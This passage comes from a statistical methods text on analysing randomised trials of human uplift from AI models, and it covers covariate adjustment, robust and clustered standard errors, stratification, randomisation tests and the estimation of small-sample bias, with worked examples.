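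| Share of subjects in arm A | No adjustment | Shared slope | Separate slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 93 | 171 | 80 |
| 60% | 49 | 72 | 49 |
| 50% | 52 | 46 | 46 |
| 40% | 78 | 79 | 58 |
| 25% | 143 | 180 | 98 |

With 75 per cent of subjects in arm A, the shared slope is about 0.61, but the best single slope is −0.28. The shared slope therefore moves the estimate in the wrong direction and almost doubles its standard deviation. With 60 per cent in arm A, the best slope is almost zero, so separate slopes give about the same precision as no adjustment.

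An uplift trial is unlikely to have slopes of opposite sign, because that would mean the people who do best without the model do worst with it. A more realistic worry is that both slopes are positive but one is much flatter.

### Does AI help weaker performers more?

The slope in the AI arm equals the slope in the internet-only arm plus the change in the treatment effect per unit of skill. If AI access adds the same number of points to everyone's score, the two arms have the same slope. If weaker performers gain more points, the slope is flatter in the AI arm, and if stronger performers gain more, it is steeper.

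Most of the early trials found larger gains for weaker performers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave ChatGPT to some of 444 college-educated professionals and found that it made their work better and faster, with larger gains for those who had done worse at baseline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents as an AI assistant was introduced, and found that novice or lower-skilled agents resolved 30 to 34 per cent more issues per hour, with little change among the most experienced.

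The slope depends on gains in points, so percentage gains can mislead. In a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, performance improved by about 43 per cent for consultants in the lower half and 17 per cent for those in the upper half. The lower half gained more points only if their starting scores were more than about 40 per cent of the upper half's, which is likely but cannot be confirmed from the percentages alone.

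Cruces and colleagues randomly assigned 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Participants with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less when working without AI, and 0.139 higher when working with it. If education is the covariate, these gaps are the slopes in the two arms, and the slope with AI is about a quarter of the slope without it.

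In other recent studies, however, stronger participants benefited more from AI. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 318 university students. Those with more prior knowledge tended to gain more from AI assistance and were more likely to use it proactively and critically. Cruces and colleagues also cite a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which AI business advice improved results for those who had been doing well and worsened them for those who had been doing badly. In a university debating competition, abler participants also gained more.

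The difference may lie in how people receive the help. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment with 40 sales agents in which a chatbot screened out uninterested customers. This left the agents with the harder cases, and the more skilled agents benefited more. The review suggests that AI is more likely to narrow the performance gap between more and less skilled workers when it assists them directly and in real time.

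An analyst planning an uplift trial should therefore expect the slopes to differ between arms, but cannot be sure which will be flatter. A large proportional difference in slope does not always affect precision much. Suppose a trial has the same education gaps as the Argentine one, equal numbers of people at each level of education, and scores with a standard deviation of 1 within each level. Even with only 20 per cent of participants in the AI arm, the standard errors from all three methods would be within 1 per cent of one another, because education predicts too little of the variation in scores for its slope to matter. A baseline test that resembles the task would usually predict more, so the choice of slope would have a larger effect.

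### Standard errors in the illustrative trial

In the illustrative trial, skill predicts much of the variation. A slope for each arm leaves only the residual e, which has variance 144. A shared slope Q leaves (2 − Q)z + e in the AI arm and (10 − Q)z + e in the internet-only arm.

Take 200 participants with 20 per cent in the AI arm, so that Q = 8.4. The variances are

no adjustment: 148/40 + 244/160 − 64/200 = 4.905

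shared slope: (6.4² + 144)/40 + (1.6² + 144)/160 − 64/200 = 5.22

separate slopes: 144/40 + 144/160 = 4.50

The last formula has no third term because each person has the same residual in both arms. The table gives the true standard errors, in points, for this design and others, using the large-sample approximation. The three-arm trial is the one from the previous section, which adds a second AI model and has 50 people in each arm.

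| Design and comparison | No adjustment | Shared slope | Separate slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal arms, 200 people | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| AI arm 20 per cent, 200 people | 2.21 | 2.28 | 2.12 |
| Three equal arms, 150 people: AI against internet | 2.72 | 2.46 | 2.40 |
| Three equal arms, 150 people: one AI model against the other | 2.43 | 2.46 | 2.40 |

The shared slope does worse than no adjustment in the second and fourth rows, but only by 3 per cent and 1 per cent. The split between the arms matters more than the choice of adjustment. An unadjusted comparison of two equal arms has a standard error of 1.90 points, which is lower than with any of the three methods when one arm has 20 per cent of the people.

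The effect of adjustment also depends on which arm is smaller. If the AI arm had 80 per cent of the participants instead, the standard errors would be 2.59 without adjustment, 2.28 with a shared slope and 2.12 with separate slopes. The shared slope would be 3.6, well below the best slope of 8.4, so it would correct too little but still reduce the standard error. When both arms have positive slopes, a shared slope increases the standard error only if the smaller arm's slope is much flatter than the larger arm's.

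Two-arm trials with positive slopes have a simple safety rule. Let arm A be the smaller. The shared slope exceeds twice the best slope when

p_A·q_a + p_B·q_b > 2(p_B·q_a + p_A·q_b)

which rearranges to

(p_B − 2p_A)·q_b > (2p_B − p_A)·q_a

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because arm A is the smaller arm and its slope is positive. The left-hand side is positive only if arm B is more than twice the size of arm A. A trial that assigns people two to one therefore cannot lose precision from a shared slope in large samples if both slopes are positive, however much they differ. When arm A has 20 per cent of the participants, a shared slope loses precision only if arm B's slope is more than 3.5 times arm A's. In the illustrative trial, it is five times as large.

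### The rule for three equal arms

With three arms, a shared slope can do damage even when all the arms are equal, as Freedman's Example 4 showed. If the slopes are positive, it hurts the comparison of C with A when it is more than twice the best slope. With equal arms, the shared slope is (q_a + q_b + q_c)/3 and the best slope is (q_a + q_c)/2, so the condition is

(q_a + q_b + q_c)/3 > q_a + q_c

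and therefore

q_b > 2(q_a + q_c)

A shared slope makes a comparison of two arms less precise than no adjustment only if the third arm's slope is more than twice the sum of the other two. In the illustrative trial, the comparison of the two AI models loses a little precision because the internet-only slope is 10 and twice the sum of the AI slopes is 8. The comparison of either AI model with the internet-only arm loses none, because the other AI model's slope is 2 and twice the sum of the slopes of the two arms being compared is 24.

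If the slope is the same for both AI models, adjusting with one shared slope stops helping the comparison between them once the internet-only slope is four times as steep. The ratio was 3.9 in the trial by Cruces and colleagues, so a second AI arm with the same education gap as the first would have put the comparison of the two models almost exactly at that threshold.

The loss stays small even beyond this point. Suppose skill made no difference to scores with either AI model but kept its slope of 10 in the internet-only arm. The shared slope would be 3.3, while the best slope for comparing the two models would be zero. Adjustment would then raise the standard error of that comparison from 2.40 to 2.49 points, about 4 per cent. The 29 per cent increase in Freedman's example requires a covariate that predicts scores almost perfectly in the third arm and much less well in the other two.

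Separate slopes avoid even the small loss. Ye, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Better Practice of Covariate Adjustment in Analyzing Randomized Clinical Trials*, derive the differences in variance between the three methods for any pair of arms, treating the participants as a sample from a larger population. With more than two arms, one shared slope is as precise as separate slopes for a comparison only if both arms' slopes equal the average slope across the whole trial. If the two arms have the same slope as each other but it differs from that average, the shared slope is less precise, as in the comparison of the two AI models.

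Even the best single slope cannot always match the precision of separate slopes. It can with two arms, because if one arm has above-average skill the other must be below average, so a single slope can make the right total correction. With three arms, the AI arm and the internet-only arm can both be above average while the third is below, and each then needs its own correction. In the three-arm illustrative trial, the best single slope for comparing the AI arm with the internet-only arm is 6, which gives a variance of 5.97, while separate slopes give 5.76.

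### When to leave the covariate out

No adjustment is easiest to justify when the covariate predicts little. If effects are constant, adjustment cuts the variance of the estimated effect by R², the share of the variation in scores that the covariate explains. An R² of 0.3 lowers the standard error by 16 per cent, but an R² of 0.05 lowers it by only 2.5 per cent. Estimating the slope also adds about 1 per cent to the variance for each covariate in a two-arm trial of 100 people, so adjusting for a covariate whose correlation with scores is below about 0.1 raises the variance overall.

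Covariates often predict the outcome only weakly. Lin reanalysed part of an experiment at a Canadian university, comparing 58 men who were offered support services and money for good grades with 99 offered only the services. Adjusting for high-school grades reduced the estimated standard error from 0.158 to 0.146 grade points, whether the regression used one shared slope or a slope for each arm. Lin considered the difference hardly of practical importance. In eight social experiments that Lin cites, R² exceeded 0.3 only when the outcome was a standardised achievement test score or Medicaid costs, and the covariates included an earlier measurement of that outcome.

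Researchers running an uplift trial can benefit more from adjustment if they give participants a baseline test that resembles the main task. If they have only years of education or a self-rating of experience, they may reasonably prefer the difference in means, which readers can check from the two averages.

### When one slope is enough

With two equal arms and a useful covariate, the shared slope is a good choice because it is as precise as separate slopes in large samples and requires fewer coefficients. Ma, Tu and Liu (2020), in *Regression analysis for covariate-adaptive randomization*, recommend it for equal allocation, partly because standard software supplies everything the analyst needs, and recommend separate slopes for unequal allocation. Ye and colleagues consider it imprecise to advise a shared slope for equal arms, because the advice does not extend to three arms or to effects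 expressed as ratios. Neither objection applies to a two-arm uplift trial that reports a difference in mean scores.

The number of coefficients matters more when there are many covariates. With ten covariates and two arms, the shared-slope regression estimates 12 coefficients and the separate-slopes regression estimates 22. *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* reanalysed 50 trials and found that separate slopes occasionally lost precision in the smaller trials when the analysts included every available covariate. For continuous outcomes, adjusting for all covariates with a shared slope made 17 per cent of comparisons newly significant and 4 per cent no longer significant, compared with 12 and 7 per cent with separate slopes.

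The difference almost disappeared when the researchers used only the three covariates most strongly correlated with the outcome. Results then became significant in 6 per cent of comparisons with a shared slope and 7 per cent with separate slopes, and lost significance in 2 per cent with either method. With one baseline test and two arms of equal size, both regressions should give nearly the same answer.

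### Unequal arms and several arms

Separate slopes are the natural default when the arms are unequal in size or there are more than two. Ye and colleagues recommend them because they never reduce precision in large samples, but note that regulators have given conflicting advice. The European Medicines Agency advised sponsors in 2015 to leave treatment-by-covariate interactions out of the primary model, while the US Food and Drug Administration permitted them in draft guidance in 2021.

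Fitting a slope for each arm is difficult when one arm is small, because its slopes must be estimated from that arm alone. Lin proposed an alternative for two arms that keeps a single slope but corrects the weighting. If arm A has a share p_A of the participants, each person in A gets a weight of (1 − p_A)/p_A and each person in B a weight of p_A/(1 − p_A). This gives the smaller arm the larger share of the total weight, and Lin called the method the "tyranny of the minority".

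In the 20 per cent design, each of the 40 people in the AI arm gets a weight of 4, and each of the other 160 gets a weight of one quarter. The AI arm therefore has four-fifths of the total weight, and the slope is close to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, the best single slope. In the earlier assignment, where the gap in mean skill was 0.25, the correction would be 0.9 points and the estimate 6.0. *A Unified Theory of Regression Adjustment for Design-based Inference* (2018) proves that this slope is optimal in completely randomised designs. When the arms are the same size, all the weights are 1, so the method is the same as ordinary shared-slope adjustment.

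Lu and Liu (2025), in *Tyranny-of-the-Minority Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments*, show that the weighted regression is more robust than separate slopes, although the two are equivalent in large samples. Fu, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Regression adjustment in covariate-adaptive randomized experiments with missing covariates*, attribute the greater robustness partly to the weighted regression having nearly half as many coefficients. By robustness they mean that the estimate changes less with small changes in the sample, additional covariates or unequal arms. The method is therefore attractive for a small two-arm trial with unequal arms and several covariates. With a single baseline test, it has only one fewer coefficient, and the analyst has to explain an unfamiliar set of weights.

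For three or more arms, Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Covariate adjustment in multi-armed, possibly factorial experiments*, describe the choice as a trade-off. Separate slopes are the most precise in large samples, but they require Q + JQ coefficients in a trial with Q arms and J covariates, compared with Q + J for a shared slope. One of their simulations has 100 participants, four arms and 20 covariates, so separate slopes need 84 coefficients. A shared slope can be more precise in trials of moderate size if the true slopes do not differ too much between arms.

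Zhao and Ding's compromise is restricted least squares, which fits a slope for each arm but forces some of the slopes to be equal. In an uplift trial with two AI models, the natural restriction is one slope for both AI arms and another for the internet-only arm. If the restriction is right, as it is in the illustrative trial, the estimate is as precise in large samples as with three slopes, here 2.40 points for both comparisons. A wrong restriction loses some precision, but the estimate still approaches the true average effect as the trial grows.

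This protection applies only to restrictions on the slopes. If an analyst also assumed that the two AI models had the same average effect, and that assumption were false, the estimates would have a bias that a larger sample would not remove. Restricting only the slopes saves one coefficient per covariate in a three-arm trial, and it stops the steep internet-only slope from affecting the comparison between the two models.

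## Computing a standard error that is not too small

Adjusting for a covariate and assuming that scores vary equally in every arm are separate decisions, as Lin pointed out against Freedman. The ordinary two-sample t-test assumes equal variances even though it adjusts for no covariates. Economists routinely adjust for covariates and use standard errors that don't require that assumption. Kranz (2024), in *From Replications to Revelations*, searched the code behind articles in leading economics journals and found that 78 per cent of about 240,000 regression commands specified robust or clustered standard errors.

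### A floor effect with no covariate

Suppose a laboratory task is so hard that almost nobody gets far using only the internet. Scores in the internet-only arm bunch near the bottom of the scale, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The AI model helps some people a lot and others not at all, so the standard deviation in the AI arm is 15 points. The trial has 40 people in the AI arm, 120 in the internet-only arm, and no covariate.

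The default formula first pools the two variances into one, (40 × 225 + 120 × 25)/160 = 75. The two estimates of the variance are then

conventional: 75 × (1/40 + 1/120) = 2.50, a standard error of 1.58

Neyman's: 225/40 + 25/120 = 5.83, a standard error of 2.42

The true variance is Neyman's figure minus S_τ²/160, which depends on the correlation between each person's two scores. If the correlation is 1, the individual effects have a standard deviation of 15 − 5 = 10 and the true standard error is 2.28. If it is −1, the standard deviation is 20 and the true standard error is 1.83. The conventional figure is too small in both cases, and a nominal 95 per cent interval based on it covers the true effect only 83 to 91 per cent of the time.

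Some rearranging shows where the error comes from. In large samples the conventional variance equals

S_a²/n_b + S_b²/n_a

which is Neyman's formula with the arm sizes swapped. Ma and colleagues derive the same limit. The formula divides the large variance of the AI scores by 120 when only 40 people produced them. If 120 people had AI and 40 did not, the two estimates would trade places, and the conventional standard error would be 2.42 against Neyman's 1.58. With 80 people in each arm, both would be 1.77.

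With three arms, the conventional standard error can be too small even when the arms are equal in size. Suppose the trial adds a second AI model whose effect differs from the first's by the same number of points for everyone, and each arm gets a third of the n participants. The variance is 225 in each AI arm and 25 in the internet-only arm, so the pooled variance is (225 + 225 + 25)/3 = 158.3. The conventional variance for comparing the two AI models is therefore 158.3 × 6/n = 950/n, while the true variance is 225 × 6/n = 1,350/n. The conventional standard error is 84 per cent of the true one, and the nominal 95 per cent interval covers the truth about 90 per cent of the time at any sample size. As in Freedman's Example 2, the error comes from the arm that is not part of the comparison. Dropping the internet-only arm from the regression would fix this here, but a robust standard error also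 works when the two AI arms differ in spread.

### The sandwich formula and Lin's Theorem 2

A robust standard error lets each person's own residual stand in for the variance of that person's score. First regress the arm indicator on the other terms in the regression, and call what is left over t̃_i. With ê_i for the residual from the main regression, the robust variance of the estimated effect is

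Σ t̃_i²·ê_i² / (Σ t̃_i²)²

The default formula replaces every ê_i² with a single average. In the floor-effect trial, t̃_i is 0.75 for a person with AI and −0.25 for a person without, so each squared residual in the AI arm has nine times the weight. The formula gives (40 × 0.5625 × 225 + 120 × 0.0625 × 25)/30² = 5.83, the same as Neyman's. In matrix notation, with X for the table of regressors, the variances of all the coefficients come from

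(X′X)⁻¹ X′ diag(ê_1², …, ê_n²) X (X′X)⁻¹

The two outer factors are identical, which is why statisticians call it the sandwich estimator.

The sandwich formula comes from a theory of random sampling, so it needs a separate justification in Neyman's model, which Lin's Theorem 2 provides. In large trials, the sandwich variance is either correct or too large, whether the regression uses a shared slope or separate slopes, and whether or not scores are linear in the covariate. With a shared slope, the excess is S_τ²/n, the variance of the individual effects divided by the number of participants. With separate slopes, the excess is the variance of only the part of those effects that a straight line in the covariate does not explain, again divided by n.

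This gives separate slopes an advantage even when the arms are equal. In the illustrative trial with two arms of 50, both adjustments have a true variance of 5.76. The robust variance is (4² + 144)/50 × 2 = 6.40 with a shared slope and 144/50 × 2 = 5.76 with separate slopes. The latter matches the true variance because the individual effects, 6 − 8z_i, are exactly linear in skill. The standard error is therefore 2.53 with a shared slope and 2.40 with separate slopes, even though the two estimates are equally precise.

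The shorter interval holds only for the people in the trial. Lin notes that the separate-slopes formula treats the average covariate as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that arises if the participants are a random sample from a larger population. In the example, that variation adds 64/100 to the variance and brings it back to 6.40. *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* (Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for yes-or-no outcomes. The effect among the participants and the effect in the larger population can share one point estimate, but each needs its own variance.

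No trial can measure the excess in Theorem 2, because each participant reveals only one of their two scores, but the spread of scores in each arm sets a lower limit on it. In the floor-effect trial, the individual effects must have a standard deviation of at least 10 however the scores are paired, so an analyst could safely subtract 100/160 from Neyman's variance. This is equivalent to following Neyman's advice to set the correlation between the two scores to 1. The subtraction would lower the standard error from 2.42 to 2.28, but few analysts make it.

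### Leverage, HC2, HC3 and Welch's correction

Theorem 2 is a large-sample result, and in small samples the plain sandwich formula tends to give a standard error that is too small. Least squares fits the line as closely to the data as possible, so the residuals are smaller than the errors they estimate. The shrinkage is greatest for people with unusual covariates, who have high leverage. A person's leverage, h_i, measures how much their own score affects their fitted value. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the leverages of all participants sum to K, the number of coefficients.

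The small-sample versions inflate the squared residuals to compensate. The last column compares each standard error with Neyman's in a trial with two arms of 10 and no covariate.

| Version | Treatment of each squared residual | Standard error against Neyman's |
|---|---|---|
| HC0, the plain sandwich | none | 5 per cent smaller |
| HC1 | multiplied by n/(n − K) | the same |
| HC2 | divided by 1 − h_i | the same |
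| HC3 | divided by (1 − h_i)² | 5 per cent larger |

HC2 equals Neyman's estimate for the difference in means whatever the sizes of the arms. HC1 equals it only when the arms are the same size, because HC1 inflates every residual by the same factor, while residuals in the smaller arm need a larger factor. HC1 is still the default robust option in the statistics package Stata, and 98 per cent of the regressions with robust standard errors in Kranz's sample used it. In HC3, each inflated residual is the error in predicting a person's score from a regression that leaves that person out.

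A covariate makes leverage uneven. In an arm of 20 whose skill scores have a variance of 1, a participant three standard deviations above the arm's mean has a leverage of about 1/20 + 9/20 = 0.5 if the regression has separate slopes, so HC2 doubles that person's squared residual and HC3 quadruples it. If two such arms share a slope, the leverage is about 1/20 + 9/40 = 0.28. An estimated variance that depends this much on one person is unstable as well as biased. Leverage can even reach 1, in which case the residual is zero and the HC2 correction divides zero by zero. This happens in an uplift trial if, for example, a regression with separate slopes includes an indicator for professional experience and only one person in the AI arm has any.

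The remaining problem is the multiplier. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side assumes that the standard error is known, and a small arm gives only a rough estimate of its own variance. Welch's correction takes the multiplier from a t-distribution with

(s_a²/n_a + s_b²/n_b)² / [(s_a²/n_a)²/(n_a − 1) + (s_b²/n_b)²/(n_b − 1)]

degrees of freedom. In the floor-effect trial this is 42, not the 158 that ordinary software would use, and the multiplier hardly changes. With 10 people in the AI arm and 30 in the other, it is 9.7 instead of 38, and the interval is 11 per cent wider.

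Cao, Pauly and Konietschke (2018), in *The Behrens-Fisher Problem with Covariates and Baseline Adjustments*, extend Welch's test to a shared-slope regression by estimating a separate residual variance in each arm. Their example compares the body weights of 39 treated rats and 13 controls, adjusted for starting weight. The adjusted difference is 4.70 by every method. The conventional standard error is 2.11 (p = 0.031), while the extended Welch test gives 2.43 with 15 degrees of freedom (p = 0.072). The treated rats' weights varied more than the controls' before adjustment and less afterwards, so the arm with the more variable raw outcomes may not be the one with the larger residual variance.

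### How often the intervals cover the true effect

Simulations of small trials mostly agree with this arithmetic. Cao and colleagues simulated arms of 10 to 40 people with three covariates. When the error variance in one arm was three times that in the other, the conventional test rejected a true null hypothesis too often if the larger arm had the smaller variance, and too rarely if the larger arm had the larger variance. The extended Welch test's rejection rate stayed close to the nominal 5 per cent throughout. For arms of 20 and 10, the swapped formula puts the conventional standard error about 15 per cent too low when the arm of 20 has the smaller variance.

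Tackney, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of covariate adjustment approaches under model misspecification*, simulated trials of 25, 50 and 100 people, assigned with equal probability to two arms. Shared-slope adjustment with the conventional standard error kept nominal coverage, even with 17 covariates and 50 people. A method equivalent to separate slopes, paired with a large-sample standard error, had coverage below nominal in the smaller trials. Most of the simulated trials had equal noise in both arms, which suits the conventional formula, so the results support a shared slope for small balanced trials but not for unbalanced ones. The low coverage with separate slopes shows that they need one of the small-sample corrections.

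The choice of version matters less as the arms grow. In simulations of a yes-or-no outcome with 150 people split two to one, *Covariate adjustment and estimation of difference in proportions in randomized clinical trials* (2023) reported coverage of 93.6 per cent with HC0, 93.9 with HC1 and 94.7 with HC2. With 900 people, all three were within about 0.1 points of 95.

Lin shows how to run such a check on a trial's own data, using the Canadian student experiment with arms of 58 and 99. Lin assumed that the money had affected nobody, kept each man's grade unchanged, and reassigned the men to the two arms 250,000 times. Lin chose to assume no effect because effects that vary make robust intervals too wide, which can hide a fault in the approximation. Thirteen kinds of interval covered the true effect of zero between 94.4 and 95.1 per cent of the time. With a shared slope, coverage was 94.5 per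 cent for the plain sandwich and 95.0 per cent for HC3.

The check assumes that scores have the same distribution in both arms, which a floor effect violates. Lin cites simulations in which Welch's test broke down when the smaller arm had 30 people or fewer and extremely skewed scores. An AI arm in which most people fail and a few nearly finish could have scores that skewed, and switching to another HC version would not fix the problem.

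Kranz simulated 608 published economics regressions with no more than 1,000 observations. HC1 and HC2 with the usual degrees of freedom rejected true null hypotheses too often, and on average they did so more often than the conventional formula. The worst cases were coefficients that depended on a handful of observations. Kranz measures this dependence by an adjusted sample size, the number of equally influential observations that would give the same information about the coefficient. The adjusted sample size for the arm indicator is 160 in an equally split trial of 160 people without covariates, and 69 in the floor-effect trial. It was far smaller in the worst cases, so over-rejection with HC2 is less of a concern in an ordinary uplift trial than these averages suggest.

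*Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) describes a rule of thumb for small samples: compute both the conventional and the robust standard error and report the larger. This protects against a robust standard error that is low by chance, but it can make intervals needlessly wide in unbalanced trials. If 120 people in the floor-effect trial had AI and 40 did not, the rule would give a standard error of 2.42 instead of Neyman's 1.58, making the interval 53 per cent wider. HC3, or HC2 with Welch's degrees of freedom, is a better default.

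Standard errors need more caution when there are many covariates. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adjustments with Many Regressors under Covariate-Adaptive Randomizations*, show that when the number of covariates is comparable to the number of participants, errors in the estimated slopes are no longer negligible relative to the standard error, and tests that ignore them can reject far too often. In the simulations in *Regression adjustment in completely randomized experiments with a diverging number of covariates* (2018), HC3 did not understate the variance. Chiang, Matsushita and Otsu (2023), in *Regression Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials with Many Covariates*, propose a bias-corrected HC3 for such cases, though a trial with one baseline test does not need it.

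### When each person answers many questions

Robust standard errors allow unequal variances but still treat every row of data as independent, and this can cause a far larger error than any discussed so far. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to two equal arms and each person answers 20 questions. The data set has 2,000 rows. If two answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the estimated effect exceeds what independent answers would give by a factor of

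1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

The true standard error is therefore 2.6 times as large as the one calculated by treating the 2,000 answers as independent. A nominal 95 per cent interval based on the smaller standard error covers the true effect only about 55 per cent of the time. The 2,000 answers provide as much information about the effect as about 300 independent ones.

The trial assigns people rather than individual answers, so the simplest remedy is to average each person's answers and analyse the resulting 100 scores. Alternatively, a cluster-robust standard error sums t̃_i·ê_i over all of a person's answers before squaring, so that errors in the same direction accumulate. When everyone answers the same questions, the two approaches give essentially the same result.

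Extra questions also add less precision than extra people. The variance of a person's average is proportional to 0.3 + 0.7/m, where m is the number of questions. Going from 20 to 40 questions lowers that variance by about 5 per cent, whereas doubling the number of people halves the variance of the estimated effect.

The same reasoning applies when researchers assign whole groups, such as teams or classes, but the number of units can be very small. Suppose 3 of 12 teams get the AI model. According to *Unbiased estimation of the OLS covariance matrix when the errors are clustered* (2022), Stata by default takes the multiplier from a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. Here that gives 11 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.2. If the team averages vary equally in both arms, Welch's formula gives only 3.5 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of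 about 3.0, because most of the uncertainty comes from the three teams with the model.

Bell and McCaffrey proposed a more general correction of this kind for clustered data, with degrees of freedom that depend on the regression. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) points out that researchers therefore cannot tell from the total number of clusters whether a trial needs the correction. For example, a trial with 50 teams may need it if only 4 of them have AI, but not if 25 do.

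### Tasks randomised within people

Researchers can instead assign tasks, so that each person does some with AI and some without, as the evaluation organisation METR did with software developers. Differences in ability then cancel out of the comparison, and the correlation that inflated the variance now reduces it. If 100 people each answer 10 questions with AI and 10 without, and the effect is the same for everyone, the standard error is 0.037 standard deviations of an answer. It is 0.116 if each person answers all 20 questions in one arm. If the effect varies between people and researchers want to generalise beyond these 100, they should subtract each person's average without AI from their average with it, and compute the standard error from the 100 differences.

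The gain in precision depends on one task not affecting the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the immediate effect of first getting help from a habituation effect, which builds up as people learn to use the help, rely on it too much or start ignoring it. Suppose AI adds 6 points at first and up to 4 more with practice, in proportion to the share of earlier tasks that a person did with it. Someone who always has AI gains 10 points, but people in a trial that randomly gives AI for half the tasks gain only about 8 on the tasks where they have it. The trial's estimate is therefore about 2 points too low as a measure of full access, and its standard error does not include this bias even when computed correctly.

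Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour of this kind. Their formal results cover tools that recommend a single decision, but they argue that the same concepts apply to chatbots. Randomising people avoids the bias but makes the estimate less precise. A trial can separate the two effects by having some people start or stop using AI at staggered times, but this design needs more participants.

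### Stratified assignment

Many trials sort people into strata, for instance by baseline skill, and randomise separately within each. This balances the arms before anyone starts work and lowers the true variance, but the estimated standard error does not reflect the reduction if the analysis leaves out the strata. If the illustrative trial, with normally distributed skill, splits 100 people at the median and assigns half of each stratum to AI, the true standard error of the difference in means falls from 2.68 to 2.51 points. Neyman's formula, applied without the strata, still gives about 2.80. Adding a stratum indicator to the regression lowers the conventional standard error to 2.63.

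Ma and colleagues prove that this simple fix is valid in large trials when the arms are equal in size. If the regression includes the stratum indicators along with any other covariates, the conventional standard error is correct for participants sampled from a larger population. When the arms are unequal, the conventional formula again pairs each arm's variance with the wrong arm's size, so the standard error can be too small. Ma and colleagues prefer separate slopes for such trials, and these therefore need a variance estimator designed for stratified assignment. If the chance of getting AI differs between strata, the estimated effect may also be biased, and a better standard error would not correct that.

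### When a randomisation test is the better check

A randomisation test computes a p-value from the random assignment instead of a standard error formula. The analyst assumes that access changed nobody's score, then uses the observed scores to compute the estimate that every other possible assignment would have produced. The p-value is the share of all assignments with an estimate at least as far from zero as the actual one. Under the hypothesis that access changed nobody's score, the test is exact at any sample size, even with skewed scores, high leverage or few clusters. The analyst can also use an adjusted estimate, provided the regression is refitted for each assignment.

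The test's weakness is that its null hypothesis is no effect on anyone. Access could help some people and harm others, leaving an average effect of zero, and the test may then reject too often as a test of the average. Lin notes that the usual version, based on the difference in means, is equivalent in large samples to a t-test with the conventional standard error. In the floor-effect trial, it would compare the estimate with a spread of roughly 1.58 points, so it would be wrong in the same way as the default formula. Dividing each estimate by its own robust standard error before comparing them largely fixes this. The test remains exact if nobody was affected, and related results suggest that it is also valid in large samples as a test of an average effect of zero.

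The test is most useful when there are too few assigned units for any standard error to be reliable, or when the assignment was unusual. It must repeat the procedure the researchers used: shuffling within strata if they stratified, moving whole teams if they assigned teams, and discarding unbalanced draws if they did so (rerandomisation). *A Comparison of Methods of Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2019) describes the theoretical properties of HC2 and HC3 under rerandomisation as not yet clear, which is a reason to favour a test that follows the actual procedure. With very few units, however, the test cannot produce a small p-value. Six teams split three and three allow only 20 assignments, and swapping the treated and control teams reverses the sign of the estimate, so the two-sided p-value cannot be below 0.1.

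## Checking for bias that shrinks with sample size and bias that does not

A standard error does not measure bias, even when it is computed correctly. Freedman's bias shrinks faster than the standard error as a trial grows, so it soon becomes negligible. Some mistakes in an adjusted analysis, however, cause biases that are as large with 100,000 participants as with 100, and a bigger trial then only narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

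### Estimating Freedman's bias from the data

For shared-slope adjustment with two arms and one covariate, Lin gives the leading term of the bias as

−(1/n) × (1/σ_z²) × mean of [(a_i − b_i) − average effect]·(z_i − z̄)²

where σ_z² is the variance of the covariate. This is the earlier term −(k_a − k_b)/n, rewritten for a covariate on any scale. It differs from zero if people at the two extremes of skill gain more, or less, from access than people in the middle.

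If the effect in the illustrative trial were 9 − 8z − 3z² instead of 6 − 8z, the average effect would still be 6 points, because z² averages 1, but the effect would also fall by 3 points per unit of z². If skill is roughly normal, z² has a variance of 2, so the mean in the formula is −3 × 2 = −6 and the bias is 6/n. With 50 people in two equal arms, the adjusted estimate is on average 0.12 points too high. Its standard error is about 3.4 points, so the bias lowers the coverage of a 95 per cent interval by less than 0.02 percentage points. The bias would have to be more than eight times as large to lower coverage to 94 per cent.

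People with very high or very low skill bias the estimate upward here. When a very skilled person is assigned to the AI arm, that arm's average skill rises, but the person's lower-than-expected score flattens the fitted slope, so the regression subtracts too little from the estimated effect. When a very unskilled person is assigned there, the arm's average skill falls and the person's low score steepens the slope, so the regression adds too much to the estimate.

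Effects that are linear in skill can also cause bias if the covariate is skewed, because a skewed covariate is correlated with its square. With the original effects of 6 − 8z and a skewness of 1, the bias is 8/n, or 0.08 points with 100 people.

Nobody's individual effect is observable, but the formula splits into two parts that the data can supply:

estimated bias = −(C_A − C_B)/(n·s_z²)

Here C_A is the covariance between the score and (z − z̄)² within the AI arm, C_B is the same covariance within the internet-only arm, and s_z² is the variance of z among all participants. Lin applied this formula to the Canadian student experiment and got −0.0002 grade points, compared with a standard error of 0.146.

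Lin warns that the check cannot prove that the bias is negligible, because it ignores higher-order terms and has its own sampling error. In the example with 25 people per arm, the estimated bias would have a standard error of roughly 0.2 points, larger than the bias itself. An estimate two standard errors too high would still be only about 0.5 points, a small fraction of 3.4.

The formula works well in Lin's simulation with 1,000 subjects, where the effect rises exponentially with the covariate. It predicts a bias of −0.003 for the shared slope, and the simulated bias was −0.003 in four of the five splits and −0.005 in the other. With separate slopes, the simulated bias ranged from −0.003 to −0.006, at most 7 per cent of the estimate's standard deviation.

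Separate slopes have a different leading term:

−(1/σ_z²) × [(1/n_a − 1/n) × mean of a_i*(z_i − z̄)² − (1/n_b − 1/n) × mean of b_i*(z_i − z̄)²]

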